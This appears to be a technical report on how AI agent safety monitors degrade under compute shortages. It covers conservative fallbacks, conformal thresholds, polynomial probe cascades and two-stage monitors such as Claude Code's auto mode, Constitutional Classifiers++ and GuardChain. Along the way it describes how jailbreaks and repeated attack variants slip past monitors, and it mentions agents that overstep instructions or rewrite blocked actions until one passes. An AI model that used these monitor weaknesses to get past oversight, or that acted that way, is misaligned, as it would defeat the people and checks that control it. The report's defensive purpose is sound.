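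Even a correct method can give a wrong bound if the software has errors. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration had a subtle omission that mattered in only one of 78 benchmark models. Rounding can also push an upper bound below the true value. The paper's implementation of interval iteration controls the direction of rounding to prevent this, and a computer-checked proof covers both the method and the code. It was about as fast as existing tools.

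All these bounds depend on the model's probabilities, and nobody knows the probability that a particular shell command will cause harm as precisely as in the example. If 0.1 is only an estimate, the monitor should use the highest plausible value, because an exact calculation with too low a probability can still allow a dangerous action.

### Soteria: verified plans for a language-model agent

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies planning and verification to agents that use tools. Its developers first use a language model to help translate a company's written policy into logical rules. For example, before cancelling a reservation, an airline agent must confirm that the passenger has not flown any part of it.

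For each request to Soteria, a language model writes a plan with explicit steps and branches. A program verifier checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path follows the rules. If a check fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again, up to a fixed number of retries. If no plan passes in time, Soteria uses the best partly verified one. In Soteria's normal mode, the agent may depart from the plan, so a separate component, SpecMonitor, checks each tool call and blocks any that would break a rule.

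With eight retries, Soteria completed 60.0% of 50 airline tasks using GPT-5.4-mini. In a second experiment, limited by time and money, it had three retries and completed an average of 50.8% of the same tasks with the same model. It broke no rules in either experiment. The first figure comes from one run and the second is the average of five, so comparing them is not a controlled test of the number of retries.

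The other methods provide a rough comparison, because none of them uses Soteria's planning retries:

| Method | First experiment, one run | Second experiment, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Soteria | 60.0% with 8 retries | 50.8% with 3 retries |
| AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| NeMo Guardrails, a language-model monitor | 40.0% | 37.6% |
| No monitor | 34.0% | 35.2% |

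The other methods changed by at most 2.4 percentage points, while Soteria fell by 9.2, or between four and five tasks. Fewer retries probably account for much of this drop. But Soteria's results in the second experiment had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so some of the drop may be chance.

The absence of violations is due to SpecMonitor, which had the same budget in both experiments. When He, Desai and colleagues removed it but kept the verified plans and eight retries, the agent committed 12 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash. SpecMonitor compares each proposed call with a record of earlier calls, which takes very little compute. Soteria therefore shows the benefit of reducing the budget for finding good plans while protecting the safety check's budget. It does not test what happens when the safety check runs short of compute.

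Soteria also has a strict mode, in which only fully verified plans can run and the agent cannot depart from them. With GPT-5.4-mini, about 49% of airline plans passed verification at the first attempt and 96% within eight retries. If these rates held in strict mode, cutting retries to zero would stop about half the plans but would not let an unverified one through. Without ready-made, verified procedures for common requests, the rates fell to 23% at the first attempt and 63% within eight retries.

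The count of zero violations covers only the rules that SpecMonitor enforces, so a harmful action that no rule covers could still go through. The airline policy needed 24 rules, which took a few hours to prepare, and the team corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

### When refusing is itself unsafe

Some operations pass through states in which stopping causes damage, so a monitor has to consider those states before the operation starts. This differs from most of the earlier examples, which treat refusal as harmless. If a monitor blocks a `git push`, for example, the files stay where they are.

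Suppose an agent moves an online shop's orders to a new database table. It pauses orders, copies the records, switches the shop to the new table and resumes orders. Finally, it deletes the old table. If the monitor runs out of compute after the first step and refuses everything else, the shop stays closed. The right fallback depends on how far the agent has got:

| Last completed step | Fallback | Why it works |
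|---|---|---|
| Pause orders | resume orders | nothing else has changed |
| Copy the records | resume orders on the old table | copying did not alter the old table |
| Switch to the new table | switch back, then resume orders | the old table is still complete |
| Resume orders | keep using the new table | the agent checked the copy before resuming |

The agent has to check the copy before orders resume, because switching back to the old table after that would lose any new orders. Deleting the old table is irreversible, but the shop works without that step, so the monitor can refuse it for as long as necessary.

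Before the agent pauses orders, the monitor must verify that every state the operation could reach has a fallback, including states where a command has failed halfway. Each fallback must end in a state where the system can safely wait. The monitor must also approve the fallback commands in advance. Otherwise, when its compute runs out, it would classify "resume orders" as unknown and block it, leaving the shop closed.

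This approval should apply only in the states for which the monitor verified it, since switching back is safe before orders resume but harmful afterwards. The fallback should also be able to run without the agent, in case the agent has failed. If the monitor can't establish all this, it should refuse the first step, while refusing is still harmless.

Soteria's cancellation procedure guarantees that a reservation ends up either cancelled or unchanged. Databases provide a similar guarantee through transactions, which apply a group of changes completely or not at all, although a long migration may not fit into one. Soteria can also check that a plan includes necessary later steps, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor that only approves or blocks individual calls cannot ensure that the agent takes those steps.

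But Soteria aborts if a tool's result violates the guarantee its developers wrote for it. Aborting prevents further calls based on false assumptions but could leave the shop closed. For such an operation, a broken guarantee should trigger a fallback that does not depend on that guarantee.

A drone in flight has the same problem, since it can't safely cut its motors and hovering drains its battery. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that looks for landing sites before anything goes wrong. During normal flight, a vision-language model, which can take several seconds to answer, examines camera images and stores the locations of suitable sites, such as empty roofs. When an alarm sounds, a faster planner calculates a route to one of them.

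A fallback prepared in advance may still be unsafe. The vision-language model sometimes suggests sites near people or cars, so FORTRESS uses a second learned method to identify dangerous areas. On data from a four-legged robot, that method's best result was an average accuracy of 90% across safe and unsafe descriptions. A stored site may also become unsafe after the model has examined it. A drone that needs a guaranteed fallback would have to check at least one site continuously and stay close enough to reach it.

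### Ordered fallbacks

The robot controller of Zhong and colleagues has four fallbacks, which it tries in a fixed order when no proposed movement passes its safety check:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that the developers have verified in advance for every state in which the robot may operate.
2. Reverse to the most recent position from which it had a permitted movement.
3. Search again, with more candidate movements and a shorter planning horizon.
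4. Ask a person to take control.

When compute is short, the robot should brake before it starts the larger search. The braking manoeuvre needs no new planning, and the robot has time to search once it is stationary. If it searched first, it could use up the time it needed to stop.

An agent could follow a similar order, first using the fallback the monitor has already approved to bring the operation to a state where it can wait, then looking for another plan or asking a person. The person might take hours to reply, so the waiting state must stay safe that long. Zhong and colleagues also require developers to report how often the robot uses each fallback, because a robot that constantly stops may be safe but is not useful.

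## Learned monitors that can stop at several depths

A sound analyser that runs out of time can fall back on a description that covers everything the program might do. Neural monitors, from probes to reasoning models, have no such fallback. They learn from examples to give dangerous actions higher suspicion scores than harmless ones. A low score does not rule out danger, and rewording the same command may change it. Stopping the calculation halfway gives a rougher score, which may be too low as easily as too high.

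Developers could not easily prove such a monitor sound, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful request to prove it against. Instead, they can measure how often the monitor clears dangerous actions and choose thresholds that make this rare. This gives them a limit on the error rate, but only for actions like the ones they measured.

### Setting a threshold with a known error rate

Suppose developers collect 999 dangerous actions that they did not use in training, and the monitor gives each one a suspicion score. The monitor then clears a new action only if it scores below the tenth lowest of these scores. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The monitor clears it only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, so the chance of a mistake is at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

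This is a simple form of conformal prediction, which turns any model's scores into statements with a known error rate. The error rate holds even if the scores are poor, but the monitor will then refuse many harmless actions because they also score above the threshold. With 99 dangerous examples, the monitor can clear only actions that score no higher than the lowest-scoring example, and with fewer than 99 the method cannot guarantee a 1% error rate.

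The guarantee holds on average across kinds of danger, so the monitor might miss almost no file deletions but 10% of data leaks. It is also an average over the calibration sets the developers might have collected, so a threshold set with an unlucky sample may fail to meet the limit. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger version, in which the threshold meets the limit with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

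Developers should also calibrate the monitor separately on dangerous actions, because conformal prediction usually guarantees the right label only for a given share of all cases. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor that labels every action safe is right 99.9% of the time but misses every dangerous action.

### A polynomial classifier that can stop early

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a probe that can use more or less compute. Their truncated polynomial classifier reads z, a list of a language model's activations averaged over the words of a prompt. Its score at order n is

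Pₙ(z) = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to n and r from 1 to 64. The part before the sums is an ordinary linear probe, which weighs each activation separately. The order-2 terms add the effects of pairs of activations, which may be suspicious together but not apart, and order 3 adds triples. A score above zero means that the prompt is more likely harmful than not.

For Gemma 3 27B, z has 5,376 numbers. The linear probe has 5,377 weights, and each further order adds 344,128, so the full fifth-order classifier has about 1.4 million.

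If developers train all five orders together, the full sum works well but the partial sums often do not. Oldfield and colleagues therefore train one order at a time, which makes every partial sum a usable classifier. They fit the linear probe and freeze it, then fit the order-2 terms to improve on its predictions, freeze those, and repeat this for each higher order.

They trained and tested the classifiers on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised attacks. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful:

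| Model that supplies the activations | Order 1 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 |

Order 5 uses about 257 times as many weights as order 1 and improves the average by at most 1.35 points. Gains are larger on some kinds of harm. With Gemma, for example, accuracy rose by almost 10 points on requests for private information about individuals. But Oldfield and colleagues note that performance often does not rise steadily as they add orders.

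### More refusals or more errors

The test that best shows the effect of truncation used three other datasets and the Gemma classifier, with the same threshold at both orders:

| Dataset | Harmful prompts missed, order 1 | Harmful prompts missed, order 5 | Harmless prompts blocked, order 1 | Harmless prompts blocked, order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 21.3% | 17.8% | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 14.6% | 10.0% | 32.6% | 32.0% |
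| HarmBench | 1.0% | 0% | none in the test | none in the test |

Stopping at order 1 makes the classifier refuse more harmless prompts but also let more harmful ones through, so it does not fail conservatively.

Developers could improve this by using the method above to choose a separate threshold for each order, so that every order misses at most 1% of harmful prompts. A weaker classifier generally needs a stricter threshold to meet this limit, so the lower orders would refuse more harmless prompts, and the refusal rate would rise as compute fell. But the higher-order terms can be positive or negative, so a particular prompt could still pass at order 1 and fail at order 5.

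Running the classifier as what Oldfield and colleagues call a cascade comes closer to the condition. The classifier adds one polynomial order at a time and stops as soon as it can label a prompt harmful or harmless with enough confidence. On WildGuardMix, the cascade often performed about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

To make the cascade monotone, the monitor must refuse if its compute runs out before any order gives a confident score, instead of using the provisional score. Each prompt's verdict then comes from the first order that gives a confident score, and a smaller budget produces either the same verdict or a refusal. However, if the linear probe confidently classifies an attack as harmless, the attack passes at every budget, because the monitor never evaluates the higher orders.

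Polynomials offer another solution, which Oldfield and colleagues do not use. The monitor can calculate the most that the missing terms could add. Since |u·z| is at most ‖u‖‖z‖, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the order-k terms cannot add more than cₖ‖z‖ᵏ, with

cₖ = Σᵣ |λₖᵣ| ‖uₖᵣ‖ᵏ.

The developers can compute each cₖ in advance. If the full classifier clears scores below t, the monitor clears a prompt at order n only if

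Pₙ(z) + Σₖ₍ₖ₎₌ₙ₊₁… cₖ‖z‖ᵏ < t,

where the sum covers the orders not yet computed. For example, if t is 0, the current score is −3 and the missing terms can add at most 2, then the final score cannot exceed −1. Each further order replaces a maximum with the actual value, so the upper bound never rises, just like the upper bounds on risk in planning.

The full polynomial would also clear everything this monitor clears early. The monitor is therefore monotone without any assumption about the data, although it still makes the full polynomial's mistakes. The bound is probably far too loose for a classifier trained in the ordinary way, because it uses the worst-case value of every missing term. Developers would have to keep the cₖ small during training, which might make the classifier less accurate.

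### How errors add up over several exits

A cascade gives a dangerous action several chances to pass. Suppose a monitor has four exits, or points at which it may stop and clear an action, and each would wrongly clear 1% of dangerous actions. If Eᵢ is the event that exit i clears a given dangerous action, then

P(E₁ or E₂ or E₃ or E₄) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + P(E₃) + P(E₄) = 4%.

If four exits each make mistakes on 1% of actions, the share of actions that at least one exit gets wrong depends on how much their mistakes overlap. It is 4% if they all err on different actions, about 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴) if their mistakes are independent, and 1% if they all err on the same actions. Exits of a single network share most of their calculations, so their mistakes probably overlap, but developers cannot assume how much.

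Limiting the risk at each exit is therefore not enough. *SAFE-KD* (2026), a method for image classifiers, calibrates a threshold for every exit and stops at the first exit that accepts. Its limit on the total risk across exits is optional.

The simplest correction divides the allowance, so that each exit may clear only 0.25% of dangerous actions and the total cannot exceed 1%. To see what this costs, suppose that the suspicion scores of harmless and dangerous actions follow bell curves of equal width, and that later exits separate the two curves better. The table shows the share of harmless actions that each exit, taken alone, would fail to clear:

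| Exit | Distance between the curves, in standard deviations | Not cleared with a 1% limit | Not cleared with a 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 43% | 62% |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 12% | 24% |
| 4 | 4 | 5% | 12% |

The correction raises the refusal rate at each exit by 7 to 19 percentage points. With enough compute, the whole monitor does somewhat better than its last exit alone, because any of the four exits can clear an action.

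The allowance need not be split equally among the exits. If the first three exits get 0.1% each and the last gets 0.7%, the last exit leaves only 6% of harmless actions uncleared, but the first leaves 72% uncleared. This makes the monitor more useful at full budget and less useful in a shortage than an equal split would.

Developers can avoid some of these refusals by calibrating the whole procedure at once. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues use one confidence threshold for all exits and choose it from the errors that the complete early-exit procedure makes on calibration data. A monitor's developers could count a calibration action as an error if any of the four exits clears it. With n dangerous actions and k errors, the formula from *Fast yet Safe* becomes

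(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 1%.

With 1,000 dangerous actions, the developers raise the required confidence until at most nine get through. If the exits mostly make the same mistakes, this requires a much smaller increase than dividing the allowance by four would.

Jazbec, Timans and colleagues designed their method for networks that choose when to stop, which they distinguish from networks interrupted by their environment. A monitor can handle both cases if it refuses anything that no exit has cleared and never withdraws a permission. Anything it has cleared before an interruption is then a subset of what it would have cleared after running all four exits, so the 1% limit holds at every cut-off.

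To limit what an attacker gains from a compute shortage, the developers also need a separate count of the attacks that early exits clear but the full network would catch. One measure in *Fast yet Safe* is the difference between the early-exit network's average error and the full network's. If early exits clear ten attacks that the full network would catch, and catch ten others that it would clear, that difference is zero.

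### Verdicts that can only lose members

A monitor can also represent its verdict as the set of labels that are still possible. The set starts as {safe, unsafe}, which means "unknown". Each exit may remove a label but never restore one, and the monitor allows an action only when the set is {safe}.

Ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee that each exit's prediction set is contained in the previous exit's set. If developers calibrate each exit separately, exit 1 may return {safe} and exit 2 {safe, unsafe}, so more compute turns a permission into a refusal. Jazbec, Forré and colleagues (2023), in *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets*, found that both conformal and Bayesian methods produced sets that were not nested. Developers can make the sets nested by keeping only the labels that every exit so far has accepted. But each additional exit can then remove the correct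 label, and in their experiments the share of sets that contained it fell below the promised level.

One approach uses anytime-valid confidence sequences, which statisticians developed for experiments where people check the results repeatedly and may stop at any time. Each step produces a set of possible answers, and the right answer stays in the set at every step with a probability of, say, 95%.

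By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The method starts a separate £1 bet against each label and removes the label if that bet grows beyond £20. If the bet against the correct label is fair, the chance of ever removing that label is at most 5%.

After exit t, the value of the bet against label y is

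Rₜ(y) = ∏ pₗ(y) / p(y | Wₗ),

where l runs over the exits so far. Here Wₗ is a randomly chosen setting of the exit's final weights, p(y | Wₗ) is the probability it gives to the label, and pₗ(y) is the average of that probability over all plausible settings. The bet against the correct label y* is fair if the method draws W from the distribution it would have after also learning from this example. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is p(W)p(y* | W)/pₗ(y*), so the average factor at each exit is

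∫ [pₗ(y*) / p(y* | W)] × [p(W) p(y* | W) / pₗ(y*)] dW = ∫ p(W) dW = 1.

The obvious problem is that the method would need to know the correct label in order to find it. Jazbec, Forré and colleagues instead draw W from the distribution based on the training data alone, so the bet is only approximately fair. They prove that the chance of losing the correct label is then at most

5% + √(1 − e⁻ᴷ),

where K measures how much this one example would have changed the weights, summed over the exits. With plenty of training data and a familiar input, K should be small. But the limit rises quickly: if K is only 0.01, it is already about 15%.

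In tests on images, sentence pairs and artificial data, the method always produced nested sets, and it lost the correct answer less often than the other methods when their sets were made nested. Its sets for images were up to about twice as large as the other methods' sets. With only two labels, doubling a one-label set gives {safe, unsafe}, so nesting would cause a monitor to refuse more often, especially at the early exits. The experiments did not include a safety monitor.

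The method did worse on one collection of sentence pairs, where the training and test data differed more. On artificial data, inputs far outside the training range usually produced an empty set, which serves as a warning. But for inputs in a gap between two groups of training examples, the method gave narrower ranges than for familiar inputs, despite having less evidence. A monitor that behaved this way could wrongly clear unfamiliar actions.

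Empty sets can also break monotonicity. A set may shrink to {safe} at exit 2 and to nothing at exit 4. If the monitor refuses on an empty set, it allows this action on a small budget and refuses it on a large one. If it keeps the earlier permission, it is monotone but ignores a sign that its statistics do not apply. A better design would make the test for unfamiliar inputs a flagging stage that must finish before the monitor allows anything.

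### Reasoning effort and accuracy

Reasoning models can stop at many more points than a network with four exits, since they can stop after any token they write. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well monitors could predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on a task. Larger models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models did better at higher reasoning effort. These reasoning monitors improved faster with effort when they could read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

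Agents that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor, so an operator who saves compute by shortening the agent's reasoning gives the monitor less evidence. Asking the agent follow-up questions recovered some of that evidence, especially at low reasoning effort.

More reasoning does not help at every threshold, however. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compared safety classifiers with and without written reasoning. Reasoning usually raised overall accuracy, but two models caught less harmful text with it when their thresholds were set to block at most 1% of harmless text. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model caught 40.0% of harmful text without reasoning and 13.8% with it. QwQ-32B, a model built for reasoning, caught 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it.

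The cause was overconfidence after reasoning. The models gave nearly all texts a probability close to 0 or 1, even when wrong, so a strict threshold could not separate mistakes from correct warnings. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number usually worked worse and caught nothing at the 1% setting on several datasets. Averaging the scores from both modes gave better results in tests on detecting false statements.

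These figures come from models that are small by current standards, and they describe a monitor that limits false positives. A monitor that fails conservative limits missed attacks first and accepts the resulting false positives, so the study's results at strict thresholds provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps it.

The study by Chegini and colleagues shows why a monitor should not act on half-finished reasoning. They stopped a model after each token and asked for its verdict. In one case, the probability it gave to "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned, so a monitor that stopped early would have allowed the text, while one that finished would have refused it. That text was actually safe, but stopping early could allow a dangerous action in the same way.

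Reasoning also changed complete verdicts in both directions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model mistakenly blocked 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. With reasoning, it allowed 705 of those but blocked 63 other safe texts that it had previously allowed. Less compute therefore meant more refusals overall, but not for every text.

Developers can make a reasoning monitor monotone by having it treat unfinished reasoning as "unknown" and refuse. The monitor must then start with the same reasoning at every budget, so that a larger budget only extends it. A "low effort" setting does not meet this requirement, because it starts a different line of reasoning that may reach a different verdict. Random word choices can also change the reasoning, so developers should fix the random seed and check that the result does not vary with machine load.

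### Changed inputs and attackers

All the error limits in this section assume that the new action is like the calibration actions. In the example with 999 dangerous actions, the new action had to be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. An attacker violates this assumption by looking for actions that rank lowest.

Suppose a monitor clears 1% of dangerous actions, and an attacker submits 100 different versions of an attack. If their chances are independent, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Once the attacker has found a version that works, they can use it every time. The monitor's error rate on that attack is then 100%, although the monitor and its calibration haven't changed. An agent with no bad intent may cause a milder form of this problem if it rewrites a blocked action until one version passes.

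Ordinary changes matter too. An update to the agent alters the activations that a probe reads, and a new tool allows actions that are missing from the calibration set. The definition of harm can also change. The polynomial classifier blocked 32% of harmless texts in the OpenAI Moderation dataset. Oldfield and colleagues believe this is mainly because the dataset's labels follow different rules from those of WildGuardMix. Actions that arrive at busy times, when compute is short, may also differ from the rest, so developers should calibrate on actions from those periods too.

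Monotonicity is easier to preserve than the error limit, because the surrounding program can enforce it for any input. Recalibrating on recent actions restores the error limit after an ordinary change in the inputs, but an attacker can search again for actions that pass the new thresholds.

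## Two-stage monitors and the loss of the expensive stage

Many deployed monitors have two stages. The first uses little compute and checks every action, and the second uses much more but reviews only the actions that the first has flagged. This saves compute because most actions are harmless and never reach the second stage. If the second stage is overloaded or fails, whether the monitor is conservative depends on what it does with flagged actions still waiting for review.

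### Claude Code's quick check and written review

Both stages of Claude Code's auto mode use the same language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its error rates in March 2026. For the single-token quick check, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking. For the written review, it receives the same input except for the final instruction, which is to reason carefully. The system can therefore reuse nearly all the computation from the quick check, and most of the extra computation is the reasoning itself.

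Anthropic tested the stages on the 10,000 ordinary tool calls and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data described earlier, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In each real case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The synthetic attempts, many of them disguised, included pushes to untrusted servers and passwords placed in web addresses.

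| Error | Quick check alone | With the written review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 | 850 (8.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| Real overeager actions missed, of 52 | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | 9 (17%) |
| Synthetic leaks missed, of 1,000 | 18 (1.8%) | 57 (5.7%) |

The written review, a clearing stage, released 810 of the 850 harmless calls that the quick check had stopped. It also released 39 of the 982 leaks and about one in nine of the overeager actions.

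The extra compute therefore led the monitor to allow more actions, a few of them dangerous. If ten overeager actions occurred among 10,000 harmless calls, the written review would release 810 harmless calls and about one more dangerous action. Most developers would probably accept that trade, since a monitor that blocks one ordinary call in twelve is hard to work with. But the example shows that a monotone monitor doesn't become safer with more compute. Extra compute can only add to the actions it allows, so the number of dangerous actions it misses can't fall.

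The size of the increase is uncertain, because nine misses out of only 52 cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% is also odd, because it works out to 3.4 actions out of 52. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic does not explain it. But the direction of the change is not in doubt, since the written review cannot catch anything that the quick check has let through.

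If the written review fails and Claude Code keeps the quick check's blocks, the monitor becomes more conservative, refusing 850 harmless calls per 10,000 instead of 40 but missing fewer dangerous actions. If Claude Code released flagged actions instead, every dangerous action would go through.

The loss can also be partial. Suppose the written review has time for only some of the flagged actions, chosen without regard to whether they are dangerous, and the rest stay blocked:

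| Share of flagged actions reviewed | Harmless calls blocked, per 10,000 | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 17% |
| Half | 445 | about 12% |
| None | 850 | 6.6% |

Permissions disappear gradually, as they should. The monitor is monotone for each individual action only if the queue also has a fixed order, so that any action reviewed at low capacity is also reviewed at high capacity.

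These figures describe the classifier in March 2026. Auto mode has since become the starting mode for new terminal and VS Code sessions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, so the two stages now affect many more users.

### What refusing every escalated exchange would cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026, protect its models against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They check each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Cunningham and colleagues built two versions, each with two stages.

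In the earlier version, both stages are language models, and the small one uses about a third as much compute as the large one. The small model checks every exchange and escalates about 10% to the large one. If the large model uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it checks, the small model uses about 0.33 units per exchange and the large model adds an average of 0.1. The small model therefore accounts for 77% of the total compute. The production version replaces the small model with a probe and escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

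| Version | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Refusals per 10,000 exchanges | Refusals if the monitor refuses everything escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, then large model | 27.8% | 3.6 | about 1,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5 | about 550 |

Refusing everything escalated is conservative in both versions, because each normally refuses only exchanges that it has escalated. But refusals would rise about 280-fold in the earlier version and 110-fold in the production version, compared with 21-fold for harmless calls in auto mode. The developers could let the monitor escalate so much because an escalation normally uses only a little compute and the user never notices it. If the second stage failed, each of those escalations would become a refusal.

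In the earlier version, an operator would also gain little by switching off the large model. This would save only 23% of the compute, and the monitor would have to refuse one exchange in ten. In the production version, switching off the second stage would save nearly all the compute.

The production version has another complication. For an escalated exchange, it combines the raw scores of the probe and the classifier:

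final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the monitor escalates exchanges with a probe score above −2 and refuses those with a final score above 0. (These thresholds are invented.) If the probe score is −1 and the classifier score is 3, the final score is 0.8 and the monitor refuses. If the classifier fails and the monitor compares the probe score alone with 0, it allows the same exchange. An operator using the probe alone must therefore refuse every exchange that the probe would have escalated.

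The available evidence does not show how many attacks the second stage lets through, because Cunningham and colleagues do not report miss rates for each stage on the same attacks. They do report how often paid testers found a serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found five in about 569,000 attempts against the earlier version, one in about 198,000 attempts against the production version, and two in about 226,000 attempts against a single large classifier that checked everything. These counts are too small to rank the systems, but they show no sign that adding a first stage that uses little compute made the monitor much easier to defeat.

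Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked. Operators should therefore test what the real system does when each stage fails, including what happens to an exchange if its review never returns a result.

### Escalating only the uncertain cases

Some monitors also let the cheap stage block actions without a review. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, a probe gives each prompt a score s, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

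- if s ≤ τ₁, allow the prompt;
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, let a language model decide;
- if s ≥ τ₂, block the prompt.

At the setting described earlier, the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Raising that share above the best setting increased the error rate, presumably because Flash then overruled the probe when the probe was right.

To fail conservatively when Flash is unavailable, the monitor must refuse every prompt the probe scores between τ₁ and τ₂, which in these tests was about 8% of prompts. Using the probe alone with a single threshold between τ₁ and τ₂ is not conservative, because it allows some prompts that Flash might have blocked. For example, if τ₁ is 0.3, τ₂ is 0.7 and the single threshold is 0.5, the probe alone would allow a prompt with a score of 0.4, which would normally go to Flash.

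GuardChain, a similar pipeline described in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the choice of fallback can matter. It detects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It first applies fixed text patterns, then a lightweight classifier based mainly on word frequencies, which gives a score from 0 to 1. GuardChain allows prompts that score below 0.35, blocks those above 0.65, and sends only the rest to a small neural network that needs a graphics processor (GPU).

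Majhi and colleagues tested it on 3,196 attacks from collections that the training data did not include, along with 100 harmless prompts:

| Version | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Without the neural network | 2,307 | 3 |
| With the neural network | 1,910 | 7 |

Removing the second stage, a neural network, lets 397 more attacks through, because the monitor then uses the first-stage classifier's best guess on uncertain prompts. If it refused all of those prompts instead, it would miss at most 1,910 attacks, since anything it still allowed would also pass the full pipeline. However, it would be refusing about 670 prompts, or 20% of this unusual test set. A test on familiar kinds of attack would have hidden the problem, because only 1.9% of prompts reached the neural network there and the F1 score was almost the same without it (0.909) as with it (0.911).

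Even with both stages working, GuardChain missed 60% of the unfamiliar attacks. The neural network alone missed about 2.5% of them, but it also blocked 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. The pipeline escalated about 670 prompts, so at least 1,240 of the 1,910 missed attacks never reached the neural network. The first-stage classifier had given these attacks low scores because they used words it hadn't learned to associate with danger. As in the polynomial cascade, such confident mistakes never reach the later stage, and a conservative fallback doesn't catch them either.

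### Reducing the second stage's workload

An operator short of compute might send a narrower range of scores to the second stage. In GuardChain, reducing the margin from 0.15 to 0.05 lowered the F1 score on unfamiliar attacks from 0.573 to 0.478. Given the pipeline's high precision, these scores imply that it caught roughly 31% of these attacks instead of 40%. With the narrower margin, the pipeline allows prompts that score between 0.35 and 0.45 without review, including some that the neural network would have blocked.

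The operator can avoid this by narrowing the range only from above. GuardChain could keep the lower threshold at 0.35 and reduce the upper one from 0.65 to 0.45. The neural network would then review prompts between 0.35 and 0.45, and the pipeline would block everything higher. Every prompt it allowed would also pass at full budget. This also uses the remaining compute well, because prompts with lower scores are more likely to be harmless, so the network is more likely to release them.

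The same rule applies to monitors whose first stage never blocks anything outright, such as the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++. Raising the escalation threshold would reduce the classifier's workload, but the monitor would allow exchanges the classifier might have refused. The operator should instead keep the threshold where it is and refuse the exchanges with the highest probe scores without sending them to the classifier.

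### Losing either stage or both

The cheap stage can fail too, for example after a faulty software update. The safe response depends on whether the expensive stage is able to clear everything that the cheap stage blocks:

| Monitor | Expensive stage lost | Cheap stage lost | Both lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | keep all the quick check's blocks | give every action a written review | allow only what the fixed rules allow |
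| Constitutional Classifiers++ (production) | refuse everything the probe escalates | refuse everything | refuse everything |
| Gemini cascade and GuardChain | refuse everything between the thresholds | refuse everything | refuse everything |

At full budget, auto mode allows an action if either the quick check or the written review clears it. If the quick check stops working, the written review can therefore take over without allowing any action that the full system would block. But the written review normally handles only about one in twelve harmless calls, so it would need roughly twelve times as much compute. Any action it has no time to review must stay blocked.

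Constitutional Classifiers++ needs the probe score to calculate the final score. With the invented thresholds used earlier, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −1 give a final score of 1.2, so the monitor refuses. If the monitor lost the probe and compared the classifier score alone with 0, it would allow the exchange.

The Gemini cascade has a different problem, because the probe can block a prompt that never reaches Flash. Flash missed 8.7% of a set of known jailbreaks, while the main probe in the study, at its own threshold, missed 2.4%. At least six in every hundred of these attacks would therefore get past Flash but not the probe. On newly generated jailbreaks the probe did worse, missing 42% while Flash missed 21%, so neither model can safely replace the other.

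If the probe fails, refusing everything until it works again seems better than having Flash take over. Flash could take over without allowing anything new if developers had it review high-scoring prompts at full budget as well and accepted its decisions. But the monitor would then use more compute and miss more of the known jailbreaks at all times, in exchange for some usefulness during a rare failure.

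Both stages of auto mode use the same model, so an outage will often stop both. Where the first stage is a probe, overload is much more likely to affect the separate second-stage classifier than the probe.

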